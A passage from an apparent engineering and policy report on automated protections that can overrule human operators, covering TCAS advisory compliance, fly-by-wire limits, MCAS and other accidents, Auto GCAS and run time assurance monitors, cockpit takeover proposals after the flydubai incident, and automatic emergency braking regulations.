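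Switzerland pointed out that the Tupolev had descended through its assigned level of 35,000 feet at about 1,900 feet a minute. It also cited a simulation in which the first pair of orders would have separated the aircraft safely if both crews had followed them accurately. Bahrain, where the Boeing was registered, thought the findings placed too much responsibility on individuals whom the system had failed to train and support. Each objection served the interests of the country that made it, but the Swiss simulation matters most for the rule that followed because it shows that the orders were sound.

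### The rule that put the advisory first

In October 2002, before publishing its final report, the BFU recommended that ICAO require pilots to follow an advisory regardless of what a controller told them before, during or after it. ICAO and national authorities then gave TCAS orders precedence over controllers' instructions, as Airbus' *Preventing mid air collisions with smart automation* (2023) recounts. Lawsuits dealt separately with who should pay for the collision.

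In 2004 the BFU asked ICAO to state more clearly that pilots should respond to an advisory immediately as indicated, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft, and should never manoeuvre in the opposite direction. Guidance from IATA, the airlines' trade association, contains the same exception for danger. Under the BFU's wording, a pilot with good reason to refuse an advisory may stay level, which keeps some of the vertical gap, but may not manoeuvre in the opposite direction, which would remove it. *Resolution advisories* (2025), from the Swiss aviation regulator FOCA, confirms that pilots must comply at once even when air traffic control has told them otherwise.

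A controller who does not know about an advisory can still contradict it. The Boeing's crew reported their advisory 23 seconds after receiving it, but the controller missed the call because another pilot was speaking to him on the other frequency. The BFU recommended that aircraft transmit advisories to controllers automatically. Researchers can also use these transmissions to check what pilots do after an advisory.

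### How often pilots comply

*The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) used a year of radar recordings from the busiest part of European airspace, covering more than nine million flight hours. Of the first advisories that crews received, 1,176 lasted at least eight seconds, long enough for a pilot to react. An earlier article on the study, *What's going on up there?* (Drozdowski and Michalski, 2020), reported one advisory per 6,567 flight hours. At that rate, a pilot who flies 800 hours a year would get one about every eight years.

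The researchers, who work for the European air traffic organisation Eurocontrol, graded the responses in two ways. Method A compares the aircraft's vertical speed eight seconds after the advisory with the speed it required. Method B asks whether the pilot had changed the vertical speed as much as could be expected by then, given the starting speed and a five-second reaction time. The radar data did not allow 144 of the 1,176 advisories to be graded. The overall figures for Method B leave out another 138, nearly all of them orders to level off, but including those orders gives the same percentages:

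| Response after eight seconds | Method A (1,032 advisories) | Method B (894 advisories) |
|---|---|---|
| Followed | 38% | 55% |
| Too weak | 24% | 31% |
| No response | Not counted separately | 9% |
| Opposite | 34% | 1% |
| Excessive | 4% | 4% |

Almost all the "opposite" responses disappear under Method B. Most advisories tell a climbing or descending crew to level off. Take an aircraft climbing at 2,100 feet a minute. A pilot who reacts after five seconds and then brakes the climb at the standard rate, by 483 feet a minute every second, is still climbing at about 650 feet a minute at the eight-second mark. Method A can class this textbook response as opposite, because the aircraft is still going up. Method B sets a target for that moment:

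2,100 − 3 × 483 + 300 ≈ 950 feet a minute

The 300 allows for radar error. Since 650 is below 950, the pilot counts as following the order. Method B is the fairer test of a pilot's effort, and SKYbrary's tool for airlines to grade their crews' responses uses only that method.

Even by the more generous method, compliance with the more urgent orders was low. Pilots followed only 30% of climb orders and 34% of descend orders, and in almost a quarter of these cases they did not measurably respond. They complied more often when the order matched what they were already doing. Crews already climbing followed 40% of climb orders, while crews who were descending, like the one over Überlingen, followed 25%. Overall, airline pilots followed 59% of orders and pilots of business aircraft followed 40%.

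To check whether weak compliance brings aircraft closer together, the researchers looked at encounters in which the aircraft came within one nautical mile horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically. Under Method B, crews who followed a climb order passed an average of 625 feet above or below the other aircraft, compared with 297 feet for crews who did not respond and 129 feet for the one crew that did the opposite. For descend orders, the figures were 393, 250 and 69 feet. In the closest case, the vertical gap was 24 feet.

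The pattern fits the arithmetic of coordinated orders, but it rests on only seven encounters in which crews followed the order and 26 in which they did not respond. Selecting encounters in which the aircraft ended up close together also over-represents those in which nobody reacted. The study did not estimate how far apart the aircraft would have been without TCAS. Level-off orders showed no clear pattern, probably because many of these aircraft were about to level off anyway.

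Some crews never receive an order because TCAS is off or set to give only traffic alerts. In a two-week sample of 122,068 airline flights, 1.4% had no working TCAS and 0.6% spent at least five minutes above 10,000 feet in the alert-only setting. The researchers think most of the crews in the second group chose that setting by mistake. Both conditions are bypasses like those in chemical plants, but they also take protection away from people on other aircraft. Another aircraft can still get an order to avoid the first one, but the first crew gets no matching order.

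More recent figures cover the number of advisories but not how pilots responded. The Swiss regulator found that reports of advisories rose in 2022 and were stable through 2024. It suggested that they rose because more aircraft now carry working transponders, so TCAS detects conflicts it would once have missed.

### The pilots' case for refusing

Pilots who do not comply may be about to level off, which TCAS does not take into account when it projects an aircraft's current path forward. If one aircraft climbs fast towards its assigned altitude while another cruises 1,000 feet above that altitude, TCAS may predict a collision even though the controller has separated them correctly. An Airbus engineer told the Flight Safety Foundation that this situation and a similar one produced more than half of all European advisories.

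*A Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to TCAS Resolution Advisories* (Londner and Moss, 2017) cites an American analysis in which 51% of advisories came when the aircraft were already safely separated by 500 feet of altitude. Another 12% came during approaches to parallel runways, although the two groups may overlap. American guidance allows pilots to decline an advisory if following it would endanger the aircraft, or if they can definitely see the other aircraft and keep clear of it.

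Londner and Moss examined 80,955 American encounters that began with a climb or descend order, and found that pilots responded in 56% of them. This rate is higher than the European one, but the test was easier, since pilots only had to reach 400 feet a minute in the right direction within 15 seconds. On parallel approaches, pilots who were descending responded to only about 7% of orders to climb. Obeying would usually have meant abandoning a landing because of an aircraft that the pilots could often see.

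With so many unnecessary orders, a pilot's objection is much more likely to be right than an objection to a reliable reactor shutdown. Suppose 51% of orders are unnecessary, and pilots refuse 80% of those and 5% of the necessary ones. The last two rates are invented, but with them 94% of refusals would be correct. The break-even ratio from the earlier calculations is then:

(0.49 × 0.05) ÷ (0.51 × 0.80) = 0.06

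Refusing reduces total harm only if obeying an unnecessary order is more than 6% as bad as refusing a necessary one. Even if refusing a necessary order caused a collision only once in 100 times, an unnecessary manoeuvre would have to do more than about 1/1,700 as much harm as a collision for refusing to reduce total harm. A detour of a few hundred feet hardly ever does that much harm, although a violent one can injure people or disturb other traffic. The rule may therefore be right to forbid refusals even if pilots are right about most of the orders they refuse.

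Londner and Moss simulated nearly four million dangerous encounters and found that those in which their model predicted a below-average pilot response rate accounted for more of the collision risk than those with an above-average rate. This suggests that the rule reduces safety more than it would if pilots refused mainly in harmless encounters. However, they estimated the model's response rates from real encounters that were mostly safe, and pilots who see an aircraft coming straight at them may respond more often than it predicts.

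Pilots who receive unnecessary orders also learn to expect that the next one will be unnecessary. Airlines can reduce these orders without relaxing the rule by having crews slow their climb or descent near the assigned altitude. Airbus' *Safe Handling of TCAS Alerts* describes a function that makes the autopilot level off earlier and more gently when a traffic alert sounds close to that altitude, so that the alert does not become an order.

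### Letting the autopilot fly the order

Under the usual procedure, the pilot disconnects the autopilot and flies the advisory by hand. Airbus offers a function that keeps the autopilot on to fly it instead. A traffic alert arms the function and a resolution advisory activates it. According to SKYbrary's *Autopilot/Flight Director (AP/FD) TCAS capability*, the aircraft starts the manoeuvre within three to five seconds and aims for a vertical speed slightly beyond the minimum that a climb or descend order requires. This addresses late and weak responses and prevents excessive ones.

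The pilots can disconnect the autopilot at any time and fly the advisory themselves, or refuse it if it would endanger the aircraft. In this report's terms, the function is a soft protection that is easy to override. But if the crew hesitates, the autopilot still follows the advisory, whereas a manual advisory is not followed until a pilot acts.

Airbus analysed more than 130,000 flights by A350s and A380s and found that crews left the autopilot on in 91% of advisories. The company sells the autopilot function and did not publish the number of advisories. If they occurred at the European rate and flights averaged eight hours, there would have been about 160. The 91% measures how often crews accepted the function, not how accurately the aircraft flew each order, so it is not directly comparable with Eurocontrol's 55%.

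*SPR for automatic responses to ACAS RAs*, from the European air traffic research programme SESAR, considers extending automatic responses to all aircraft with TCAS. In 2021, about a third of A330s and of A320-family aircraft had the function in use. Airbus has fitted it to new A320-family aircraft since 2017, so the share should rise as airlines replace older ones.

Having the autopilot fly the advisories would probably help most with crews who are slow, startled or too gentle on the controls. It might not have prevented the collision over Überlingen. The Tupolev's crew switched off the autopilot's control of pitch in the same second that TCAS issued its climb advisory, because the controller had told them seven seconds earlier to descend.

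## Flight-control protections that can overrule a pilot

A TCAS order takes effect only if a pilot, or an autopilot that the pilot can disconnect, carries it out. Some flight-control computers go further and limit or counteract the pilot's inputs. On a fly-by-wire aircraft, the controls send electronic signals to computers, which move the surfaces on the wings and tail, so the computers can change a command before it takes effect. According to Mint, an Indian business newspaper, Airbus computers can reject a command that breaks a safety limit, while Boeing's usually resist it and leave the decision to the pilot.

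### Limits and resistance

The most important Airbus limit concerns the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If it becomes too large, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift. MiGFlug's *A Sensor Failure Stripped an A320’s Stall Protection* explains that when the pilot of an A320 pulls the control stick fully back, the aircraft flies at its largest usable angle of attack and does not exceed it. Airbus's hard protections also limit how steeply the aircraft can bank (67 degrees) and how hard it can pull up (2.5 times the force of gravity).

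Boeing's fly-by-wire 777 has soft protections against similar dangers. The control column becomes heavier as the aircraft slows towards a stall, and the control wheel pushes back when the bank exceeds about 35 degrees. A pilot who pushes or pulls hard enough can go beyond either limit.

Hard protection helps most when a pilot has to react violently and has no time to be precise. A crew that suddenly sees a mountain ahead can pull the stick fully back and get nearly the best climb available without risking a stall. With soft protection, a frightened crew has to find the stall limit by feel.

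Supporters of soft protection point to emergencies in which exceeding a limit may save the aircraft. In February 1985 a China Airlines Boeing 747 lost power in one engine over the Pacific, rolled over and fell more than 30,000 feet. The crew recovered with a pull of about five times the force of gravity, which bent the wings and tore off parts of the tail, but everyone survived. An Airbus would have limited the pull to half that. But an Airbus might never have rolled over, because its computers would have opposed the roll earlier, so the case does not show which approach is safer. Accident statistics do not show this either, because Airbus and Boeing aircraft also differ in age, routes and pilot training.

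### When the sensors disagree

An Airbus's computers can enforce a limit only if they have accurate data on how the aircraft is flying. An A320 has three air data references (ADRs), units that calculate values such as airspeed and altitude from sensors on the fuselage. If two units show 140 knots and the third shows 180, the computers can discard the third. If only two units are left and their readings differ, nothing in the readings shows which is right. The computers then change from Normal Law, the set of rules with all the protections, to Alternate Law, which has fewer. Alternate Law has no hard limit on angle of attack. Instead, the pilot gets a stall warning and, in some conditions, a gentle nose-down push that the pilot can override.

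It is sensible to withdraw a flight-control protection when the sensor readings it relies on become unreliable, but this gives the pilot more responsibility just as the crew loses those readings too, as happened on Air France 447 in 2009.

A British Airways A320 had a failure of this kind on approach to London Heathrow from Düsseldorf on 6 July 2026. The UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB) notified its French counterpart, BEA, which published a preliminary summary, *Serious incident to an Airbus A320 operated by British Airways*. An air data reference (ADR) failure triggered a stall warning during the approach. The crew flew the aircraft in Alternate Law and declared an urgency. A second stall warning sounded at 3,000 feet, followed by a "possible aggressive recovery". The crew upgraded the urgency to a mayday and landed without further trouble.

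IBTimes UK's *British Airways Jet Issues Emergency Mayday Over London After Mid-Air Stall Warnings* reports that the crew abandoned the first approach, worked through their checklists in a holding pattern and received a second stall warning on their next attempt. The aircraft descended to about 2,200 feet during the recovery. Newspapers also reported a mistake by the first officer, which the AAIB has not confirmed. The AAIB has not publicly established whether the aircraft stalled, or why one failed unit led to Alternate Law when the two remaining units would ordinarily keep an A320 in Normal Law.

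The crew had to respond to the second warning within seconds, whether or not it was true. Pilots recover from a stall by lowering the nose, which loses height. This crew lost 800 feet, more than a quarter of their height. At 500 feet, responding the same way to a false warning could have crashed an aircraft that was flying normally, but ignoring a true warning could have been just as deadly.

### Qantas 72

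On Qantas Flight 72, the computers failed to detect false data and activated a hard protection against a danger that did not exist. On 7 October 2008, the Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth with 315 people aboard. One of its three air data units began sending brief false values, including angles of attack of about 50 degrees when the true angle was a few degrees. The aircraft pitched down abruptly, throwing people and loose objects against the ceiling. The captain pulled back on his stick, but at first the aircraft did not seem to respond. Within three minutes, it pitched down again, less violently. At least 119 people were hurt, 12 of them seriously, and the crew diverted to Learmonth in Western Australia.

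The computers compared readings from the three units. When one reading jumped away from the others, the computers ignored it and used a stored value for 1.2 seconds. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau found that if a second false jump was present when the 1.2 seconds ended, the computers could accept it as genuine. The protections then pushed the nose down to prevent a stall. Airbus later changed the method.

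Australian investigators knew of no other case in which this gap had caused a pitch-down in over 28 million flight hours by A330s and the related A340s. Ordinary flight testing was very unlikely to reveal something so rare. The system was very reliable, but the pilots could do nothing about the error while it lasted. The harm was limited because each false command was brief and the aircraft had plenty of altitude.

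### MCAS and the 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX had neither advantage in its two crashes. Boeing had fitted this version with larger engines, mounted further forward. At high angles of attack, the engines generated extra lift, which made the control column easier to pull when certification rules required it to get harder. Boeing corrected this with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by turning the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

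The original MCAS acted on one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors without comparing it with the other. It could turn the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees in a little over nine seconds. A pilot could interrupt the movement with a switch on the control column that adjusts the stabiliser electrically, but MCAS would start again five seconds after the pilot released the switch if the sensor still showed a high angle. Pulling the column back, which stops other automatic stabiliser movements on a 737, did not stop MCAS. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

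On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor on Lion Air Flight 610 gave an angle-of-attack reading about 21 degrees too high. MCAS activated more than 20 times, pushing the nose down. The captain repeatedly corrected it, then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were shorter. The nose-down movements accumulated, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard. On 10 March 2019, another false sensor reading triggered MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, which crashed, killing 157 people.

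MCAS was a soft protection, since a pilot could resist it or switch off the electric motor that turned the stabiliser. Boeing's safety case relied on pilots doing this quickly. US guidance assumed they would respond within about four seconds, during which MCAS would move the stabiliser by about 1.1 degrees. In a simulator test years before the crashes, one of Boeing's own pilots took more than ten seconds, long enough for MCAS to move it the full 2.5 degrees, and called the result catastrophic.

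The NTSB also found the assumption weak because Boeing's tests of pilots' responses to a false activation reproduced only the stabiliser movement. In the Lion Air and Ethiopian accidents, a false angle-of-attack reading also triggered airspeed and altitude warnings and shook the captain's control column to warn of a stall. The crews had to find the cause of the stabiliser movement while dealing with these other warnings.

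Boeing's defenders argued that a well-trained crew could cope, and they had some evidence. Of the three crews known to have faced the fault, one saved the aircraft. That crew, flying the Lion Air aircraft the day before it crashed, switched off the electric motor and continued to Jakarta, but they had a third pilot in the cockpit to help. Boeing later told airlines about the procedure, and the Ethiopian crew also switched the motor off. By then the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not turn the stabiliser back by hand against the force of the air on the tail. They appear to have switched the motor on again, and MCAS pushed the nose down once more.

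The FAA cleared a redesign in November 2020, after a 20-month grounding. The new software compares readings from both sensors and disables MCAS for the rest of the flight if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. MCAS also activates only once each time the angle of attack becomes high, and it cannot move the stabiliser further than the pilot can counter by pulling the column.

Comparing the two sensors makes MCAS much less likely to activate when it shouldn't, but more likely to stay off when it is needed, like a reactor channel arrangement that needs two signals out of two. This is a good trade-off because the aircraft can fly without MCAS. The European regulator tested the aircraft with MCAS off and found it stable. Two sensors would not be enough for a protection that an aircraft could not fly without, because switching it off after a disagreement would itself be dangerous.

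### Stopping the machine is not undoing what it has done

Before the Ethiopian crew's trouble with the stabiliser, a crew had similar trouble in an Airbus with older controls. On 26 April 1994, a China Airlines A300 was about to land at Nagoya, Japan, when the first officer accidentally triggered go-around mode, which makes the aircraft abandon the landing and climb. The crew then engaged the autopilot with that mode still active. The first officer pushed the control column forward to keep descending, while the autopilot moved the stabiliser in the opposite direction to make the aircraft climb.

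A firm push on the column disconnects the autopilot on many aircraft, but on this one it did not do so in go-around mode. The pilot and the autopilot worked against each other for about half a minute, until the stabiliser had moved almost to its limit. When the crew disconnected the autopilot, the stabiliser stayed where it was. An automatic protection against stalling then increased the engines' thrust, which pushed the nose up further. The aircraft climbed steeply, stalled and crashed, killing 264 of the 271 people aboard.

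The crew could have overridden the autopilot at any time by pressing a button, so in that sense they had final authority. Instead they used another method that pilots naturally try, and the cockpit did not make their conflict with the autopilot obvious. The year before, Airbus had recommended a modification that would have made the autopilot disconnect when a pilot applied force to the controls. China Airlines planned to install it when the computers next needed repair.

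At Nagoya and over Ethiopia, switching off the automation stopped it from making things worse but left the horizontal stabilizer in a dangerous position. Designers who rely on an override therefore need to test how the aircraft handles after a late override. Limiting how far the automation can move the controls, as Boeing eventually did with MCAS, gives a pilot who reacts late a better chance of recovering.

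### Fighter jets that pull up by themselves

The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes control in a far more dangerous setting and has a good record. It compares a fighter's predicted path with a digital terrain map. When a crash is imminent, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at about five times the force of gravity.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a rescue over Arizona in May 2016. A student pilot fainted from turning an F-16 at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. A recorded voice told him to pull up and his instructor shouted over the radio, but he could not respond. Auto GCAS recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

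*Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (2025) puts the incapacitation after such a faint at 28 seconds. At the speed the student was falling, he would have dropped more than 25,000 feet in that time, which is more height than he had, so no warning could have helped him.

The designers ranked "do no harm" first among the system's requirements, "do not interfere" second and "prevent collisions" third. To avoid doing harm, the system lets the pilot interrupt a recovery, and it must not act if a component it depends on has failed, if the aircraft is refuelling in the air or if it is flying too slowly for the manoeuvre. To avoid interfering, it must not act during a landing, and the pilot can turn it off. The pilot can also choose smaller safety margins for low flying, which give less protection. Hobbs and colleagues report that this ranking was critical to pilots'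 acceptance. One pilot said during development that a single false recovery would probably make pilots switch the system off, so frequent false recoveries would have led to the system being off when it was needed.

To avoid nuisance activations, the system waits until almost the last moment. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds and angles, started a recovery when they felt they had to, and rated its timing and their anxiety. The designers decided from the results that an automatic recovery would not be a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the point where pulling up would leave the aircraft just scraping the ground. At 400 knots, an aircraft covers about 1,000 feet in that time. An alert pilot would already have pulled up, so an activation is strong evidence that the pilot is unconscious, disoriented or unaware of the ground.

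The late trigger also makes the system's successes easier to count. After most automatic actions, investigators have to guess whether the person would have acted in time, but here the pilot had at most 1.5 seconds left. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, from the US Air Force Research Laboratory, credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots in service since September 2014. The laboratory attributes 75% of F-16 fatalities to flying a controllable aircraft into the ground. It says Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of these, or about 74% of all F-16 fatalities, though this is a claim about the system's capability rather than a result from service.

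Airlines could not simply copy this success. A fighter pilot can tolerate a sudden pull of five times the force of gravity, but far gentler forces injured passengers on Qantas 72. An airliner also spends much of its time near the ground on approach, where a system that acts at the last moment has to distinguish a landing from a crash. The order of priorities would be easier to copy. A rule against acting on failed inputs would have stopped the original MCAS if the software had checked for the failure.

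### A simple monitor over a complex controller

Auto GCAS is an example of run time assurance. In this design, a primary controller, which may be a person or a complicated program, flies the aircraft or drives the car. A much simpler monitor checks each command, and a backup controller takes over if the command would lead to a state from which the vehicle could not safely recover. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) points out that the human pilot is the "black box" in Auto GCAS, because nobody can verify how the pilot works, while engineers can inspect the monitor.

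A car approaching a wall shows how the method works. If the car is d metres from the wall, is moving towards it at v metres a second and can brake by at most a metres a second every second, it can still stop in time only if:

v² ≤ 2 × a × d

At 25 metres a second (90 km/h), braking at 8 m/s², the car needs 39 metres to stop, so at 30 metres from the wall it can no longer avoid a collision. Many times a second, the monitor calculates where the driver's next command would put the car. It lets the command through if the car could still stop from there, and otherwise applies the brakes fully.

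If the car starts in a safe state, it stays in one, because the monitor only lets through commands that lead to another safe state, and full braking from a safe state always stops the car in time. The proof holds whether the driver is a careless or malicious person or a neural network. According to Hobbs and colleagues, engineers therefore don't need to repeat the verification when they change the primary controller, and a more complex controller does not make the monitor harder to verify. For an aircraft, a formula like this is usually too difficult to find, so the computer simulates the recovery manoeuvre in advance, as Auto GCAS does with its roll and pull-up.

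The proof depends on the measurements being accurate. Suppose the distance sensor reads ten metres too high. The monitor then brakes when the wall is actually 29 metres away, and the car hits it at about 13 metres a second, even though the logic has worked exactly as the engineers proved it would. The protections on Qantas 72 and the 737 MAX failed in a similar way, although they were not verified monitors of this kind. Auto GCAS needs separate checks for the same reason. Hobbs and colleagues warn that if a navigation unit fails, Auto GCAS could roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground.

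The monitor also adds cost, parts that can fail and another target for hackers, and Hobbs and colleagues advise against it where a simple controller would do. Two monitors can also conflict. For example, avoiding a hill may take an aircraft into forbidden airspace, so someone has to decide beforehand which monitor takes priority.

A newer version replaces the sudden takeover with a gradual one. In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) tested software that mixes the pilot's command with a safe backup manoeuvre on a modified F-16. A number between 0 and 1 sets the mixture and rises as the aircraft nears a limit. At 0 the pilot has full control, and at 1 the backup manoeuvre replaces the pilot's command.

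The researchers flew 14 test scenarios in five flights, with limits on altitude, acceleration and location. The aircraft stayed within the limits every time, even when the pilot deliberately tried to break them. Those attempts are also a fair test of protection against a hostile pilot. If the 14 scenarios are treated as a random sample, the result is still consistent with a failure rate as high as 19% at 95% confidence. The mathematical proof is stronger evidence about unsafe commands than the flights, which mainly show that the calculation can run on a real jet.

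### The flydubai attack

Protection against a hostile pilot became a pressing question on 30 September 2026, when a flydubai Boeing 737 MAX 8 flying from Dubai to Tel Aviv with more than 170 people aboard dived over Saudi Arabia. Gulf News' *flydubai incident* reports that prosecutors in the United Arab Emirates allege the co-pilot attacked the captain with the cockpit's emergency axe and planned to crash into the passenger terminal at Ben Gurion Airport. By their account, an off-duty pilot noticed the cockpit door opening and closing, entered with the access code and restrained the co-pilot with the help of a cabin crew member and passengers. Off-duty crew then landed the aircraft at Tabuk. Earlier reports said the injured captain had unlocked the door.

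The allegations remain under investigation. Lampert, Hepher and colleagues (2026) reported in *Exclusive-Saudi Arabia launches air safety probe into flydubai incident, sources say* that Saudi Arabia had begun a safety investigation alongside the criminal one, although international practice does not require a safety investigation after a deliberate act.

No automatic system in current airline service would have taken control from a conscious pilot. AIN's *Emergency autoland reshapes light aircraft market* (2026) reports that Autoland gained approval for its first twin-engine jet in February, but anyone can disengage it by pressing a button. A pilot can also interrupt Auto GCAS. It does not act during landings, so an attacker aiming at an airport terminal might be able to avoid triggering it by making the attack look like an approach.

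A system meant to stop such a pilot would first have to identify one. In ПРАЙМ's *Эксперт допустил внедрение автоматической посадки самолета* (2026), the Russian aviation analyst Oleg Panteleev said that such a system is technically possible, but that a steep descent alone would not justify removing a pilot, because a loss of cabin pressure can also require a steep descent. On flydubai flight FZ1073, the descent rate might have been enough. Geo News' *flydubai co-pilot attacked pilot with axe, attempted 'terrorist' attack, says UAE* (2026) reports a drop of about 16,625 feet in just over 30 seconds, and Khaleej Times' *Flydubai reserves further comment as probe into FZ1073 ‘terrorist act’ continues* (2026) reports more than 14,000 feet in under 30 seconds. Both work out to around 30,000 feet a minute, several times faster than a normal emergency descent.

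The same test would have missed the Germanwings crash of 2015. The Tribune's *Aviation after flydubai scare* recounts how a co-pilot locked the captain out and flew into the French Alps, killing all 150 people aboard. The descent took about ten minutes, at a rate an air traffic controller might have considered routine. A terrain monitor that the pilot could not switch off would have had a better chance of preventing the crash, because it uses the location of the terrain and does not have to infer the pilot's intentions. Even if it kept the aircraft off the mountain, a person or an automated system would still have had to land before the fuel ran out.

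False takeovers could outnumber real ones even if they were rare. Suppose one flight in 100 million has a hostile pilot, and the machine wrongly takes control on one flight in ten million. Ten of every 11 takeovers would take control from an innocent crew. The system could still be worthwhile if the machine can land safely. If it crashes on one takeover in 100, it would cause about 0.11 crashes for every crash that a hostile pilot would have caused. If it crashes on more than one in 11, it would kill more people than it saves. These rates are invented, and nobody has enough cases to measure the real ones.

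A takeover from the ground would not rely on the machine's judgement, but it would need a radio link that an attacker might use. Mint describes a 2006 Boeing patent for an "uninterruptible autopilot", which would isolate the pilots after a security breach and give control to a certified pilot on the ground through an encrypted satellite link. No airliner uses it, and The Indian Express' *Smit Machchhar’s heroism forces a rethink of cockpit safety* argues that this is partly because no regulator has been willing to decide who would hold the key. In the example above, one successful hijacking of the link in about 110 million flights would cancel the benefit. An attacker who found a software flaw might also be able to seize many aircraft at once, which no single pilot can do.

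The reinforced cockpit doors that airlines fitted against hijackers after the attacks of 11 September 2001 created a different danger, because a pilot can keep them locked from inside. The aviation security expert Philip Baum, quoted in enikos.gr's *Στο μικροσκόπιο εκ νέου οι όροι για την ασφάλεια του πιλοτηρίου*, says that pilot suicide has since killed more people on commercial aircraft than terrorism has, in most cases because people outside the cockpit could not get in. A lock on the flight controls could create the same problem. The flydubai passengers survived because another pilot reached the cockpit and could fly the aircraft. If a system had disabled the cockpit controls, it would have had to identify him as a rescuer and restore them, or land the aircraft itself.

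## Emergency braking and stopping in road vehicles

An aircraft's protections have to keep it flying, whereas stopping usually makes a car safe. But stopping can be a mistake if a car brakes hard for a shadow and the vehicle behind hits it, or if it waits at a failed traffic light and blocks a fire engine.

### One second at 60 km/h

Automatic emergency braking uses cameras, radar or other sensors to detect objects ahead, estimate how they are moving and predict whether the car will hit them. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) set requirements for the technology in a standard called FMVSS 127. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) describes a system that applies the brakes if the driver has not, or adds force if the driver is braking too gently. Like TCAS, such a system bases its decisions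 on the time left before a collision.

Suppose a car is approaching a stationary vehicle at 60 km/h, or 16.7 metres a second, on a dry road where it can brake at 8 m/s². To stop, it needs:

16.7² ÷ (2 × 8) ≈ 17.4 metres

At 60 km/h the car covers that distance in 1.04 seconds, so braking that starts any later cannot prevent the collision.

If the car warns its driver 0.8 seconds before it brakes, the warning sounds 30.7 metres from the obstacle. *UN Regulation No. 152* (2020), which many countries outside the United States apply, normally requires at least 0.8 seconds' notice when automatic braking cannot fully avoid hitting another car. A driver who presses the brake pedal one second after the warning, the delay used in some US tests, has 14 metres left. Without automatic braking, that driver hits the obstacle at 26 km/h, and one who takes 1.5 seconds hits it at 49 km/h.

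The driver's reaction time also limits what an override can achieve. If the car brakes for an obstacle that does not exist and the driver takes one second to respond, the car has already slowed from 60 to 31 km/h. Pressing the accelerator then may shorten the braking, but it comes too late to help a driver following closely behind.

At higher speeds, the software has to decide earlier whether to brake. To avoid a collision, a car must begin braking 0.7 seconds before the predicted impact at 40 km/h, but 1.4 seconds before it at 80 km/h with the same brakes. In the extra time, the vehicle ahead may turn off the road or the driver may steer around it. If a regulator requires complete avoidance at high speed, the software must therefore act on a less certain prediction.

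The original text of Regulation 152, which regulators have since amended, allows some impacts. A passenger car must avoid a stationary car at up to 40 km/h, but at 60 km/h it may hit one at up to 35 km/h. A car with strong brakes could meet that limit by starting to brake only 0.7 seconds before impact. FMVSS 127 permits no contact in its tests. The car must stop without the driver's help from up to 80 km/h, and from up to 100 km/h in tests where the brake pedal is also pressed.

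### What the driver can override

Under Regulation 152, emergency braking is a soft protection, which a driver can interrupt with any positive action that shows awareness of the emergency, such as flooring the accelerator or using the indicator. The carmaker must give the testing authority a list of these actions. However, a frightened driver who mistakes the accelerator for the brake gives the car the same input. In the fatal Tesla crash that led to a verdict against the company in August 2025, the driver's foot on the accelerator had also stopped the cruise control from braking.

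The United Nations text also limits how drivers can turn off the braking function. If a car has an off switch, using it must take at least two deliberate actions, and the switch must not work above 10 km/h. The function comes back on the next time someone starts the car.

The US standard is stricter about switching off automatic emergency braking, but it has no requirements on interrupting braking that has already begun, which leaves overrides to carmakers. eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* prohibits an off switch except in police vehicles. Carmakers may also let the function switch off in a towing mode, in low-range four-wheel drive or when another system would interfere with it.

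UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping systems, which control both steering and speed on motorway-type roads for extended periods, according to the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles*. The driver can generally take back control at any time. The regulation allows hard protection only when the system detects that the driver's input is about to cause a collision. The system may then reduce or suppress the effect of that input.

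This exception could save a driver who wakes suddenly and swerves towards a lorry in the next lane. Like hard protection against a lane change, it could also block a driver from steering around debris that the sensors have missed. The regulation permits suppression but does not require it, so a carmaker that doubts its sensors can leave the driver in control.

### The dispute over spurious braking

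NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) records that carmakers asked the agency to change the no-contact requirement because they expected it to cause more spurious braking. Toyota argued that cars would have to brake before their software could tell what the driver ahead intended. Volkswagen made a similar argument about pedestrians, who may change course to avoid the car. The carmakers' trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, simulated a pedestrian emerging from behind an obstruction and found that a compliant car would have to respond within 0.35 seconds, faster than a human driver following it could.

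Toyota and Volkswagen wanted the tests to allow contact at up to 10 km/h. NHTSA estimated that allowing such contact with pedestrians would cause 2,192 more minor injuries, 31 more moderate injuries, three more serious injuries and one more death a year. It called the predicted increase in spurious braking speculative because the companies had offered no data on its size.

NHTSA had no such data either. Its cost-benefit analysis assumed that cars built to the new standard would brake needlessly as often as existing cars. That assumption is weak because the rule requires earlier braking, which could make needless braking more common, although better sensors could offset the effect.

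Even a small increase in spurious braking could matter. NHTSA expected the standard to prevent at least 24,000 injuries a year. If one spurious braking event in 1,000 injured someone, 24 million additional events a year would cancel that benefit. The United States has roughly 280 million cars and light trucks, so each would need to brake spuriously only once more every 12 years. The one-in-1,000 rate is invented, but the calculation shows why a few test-track runs cannot settle the dispute.

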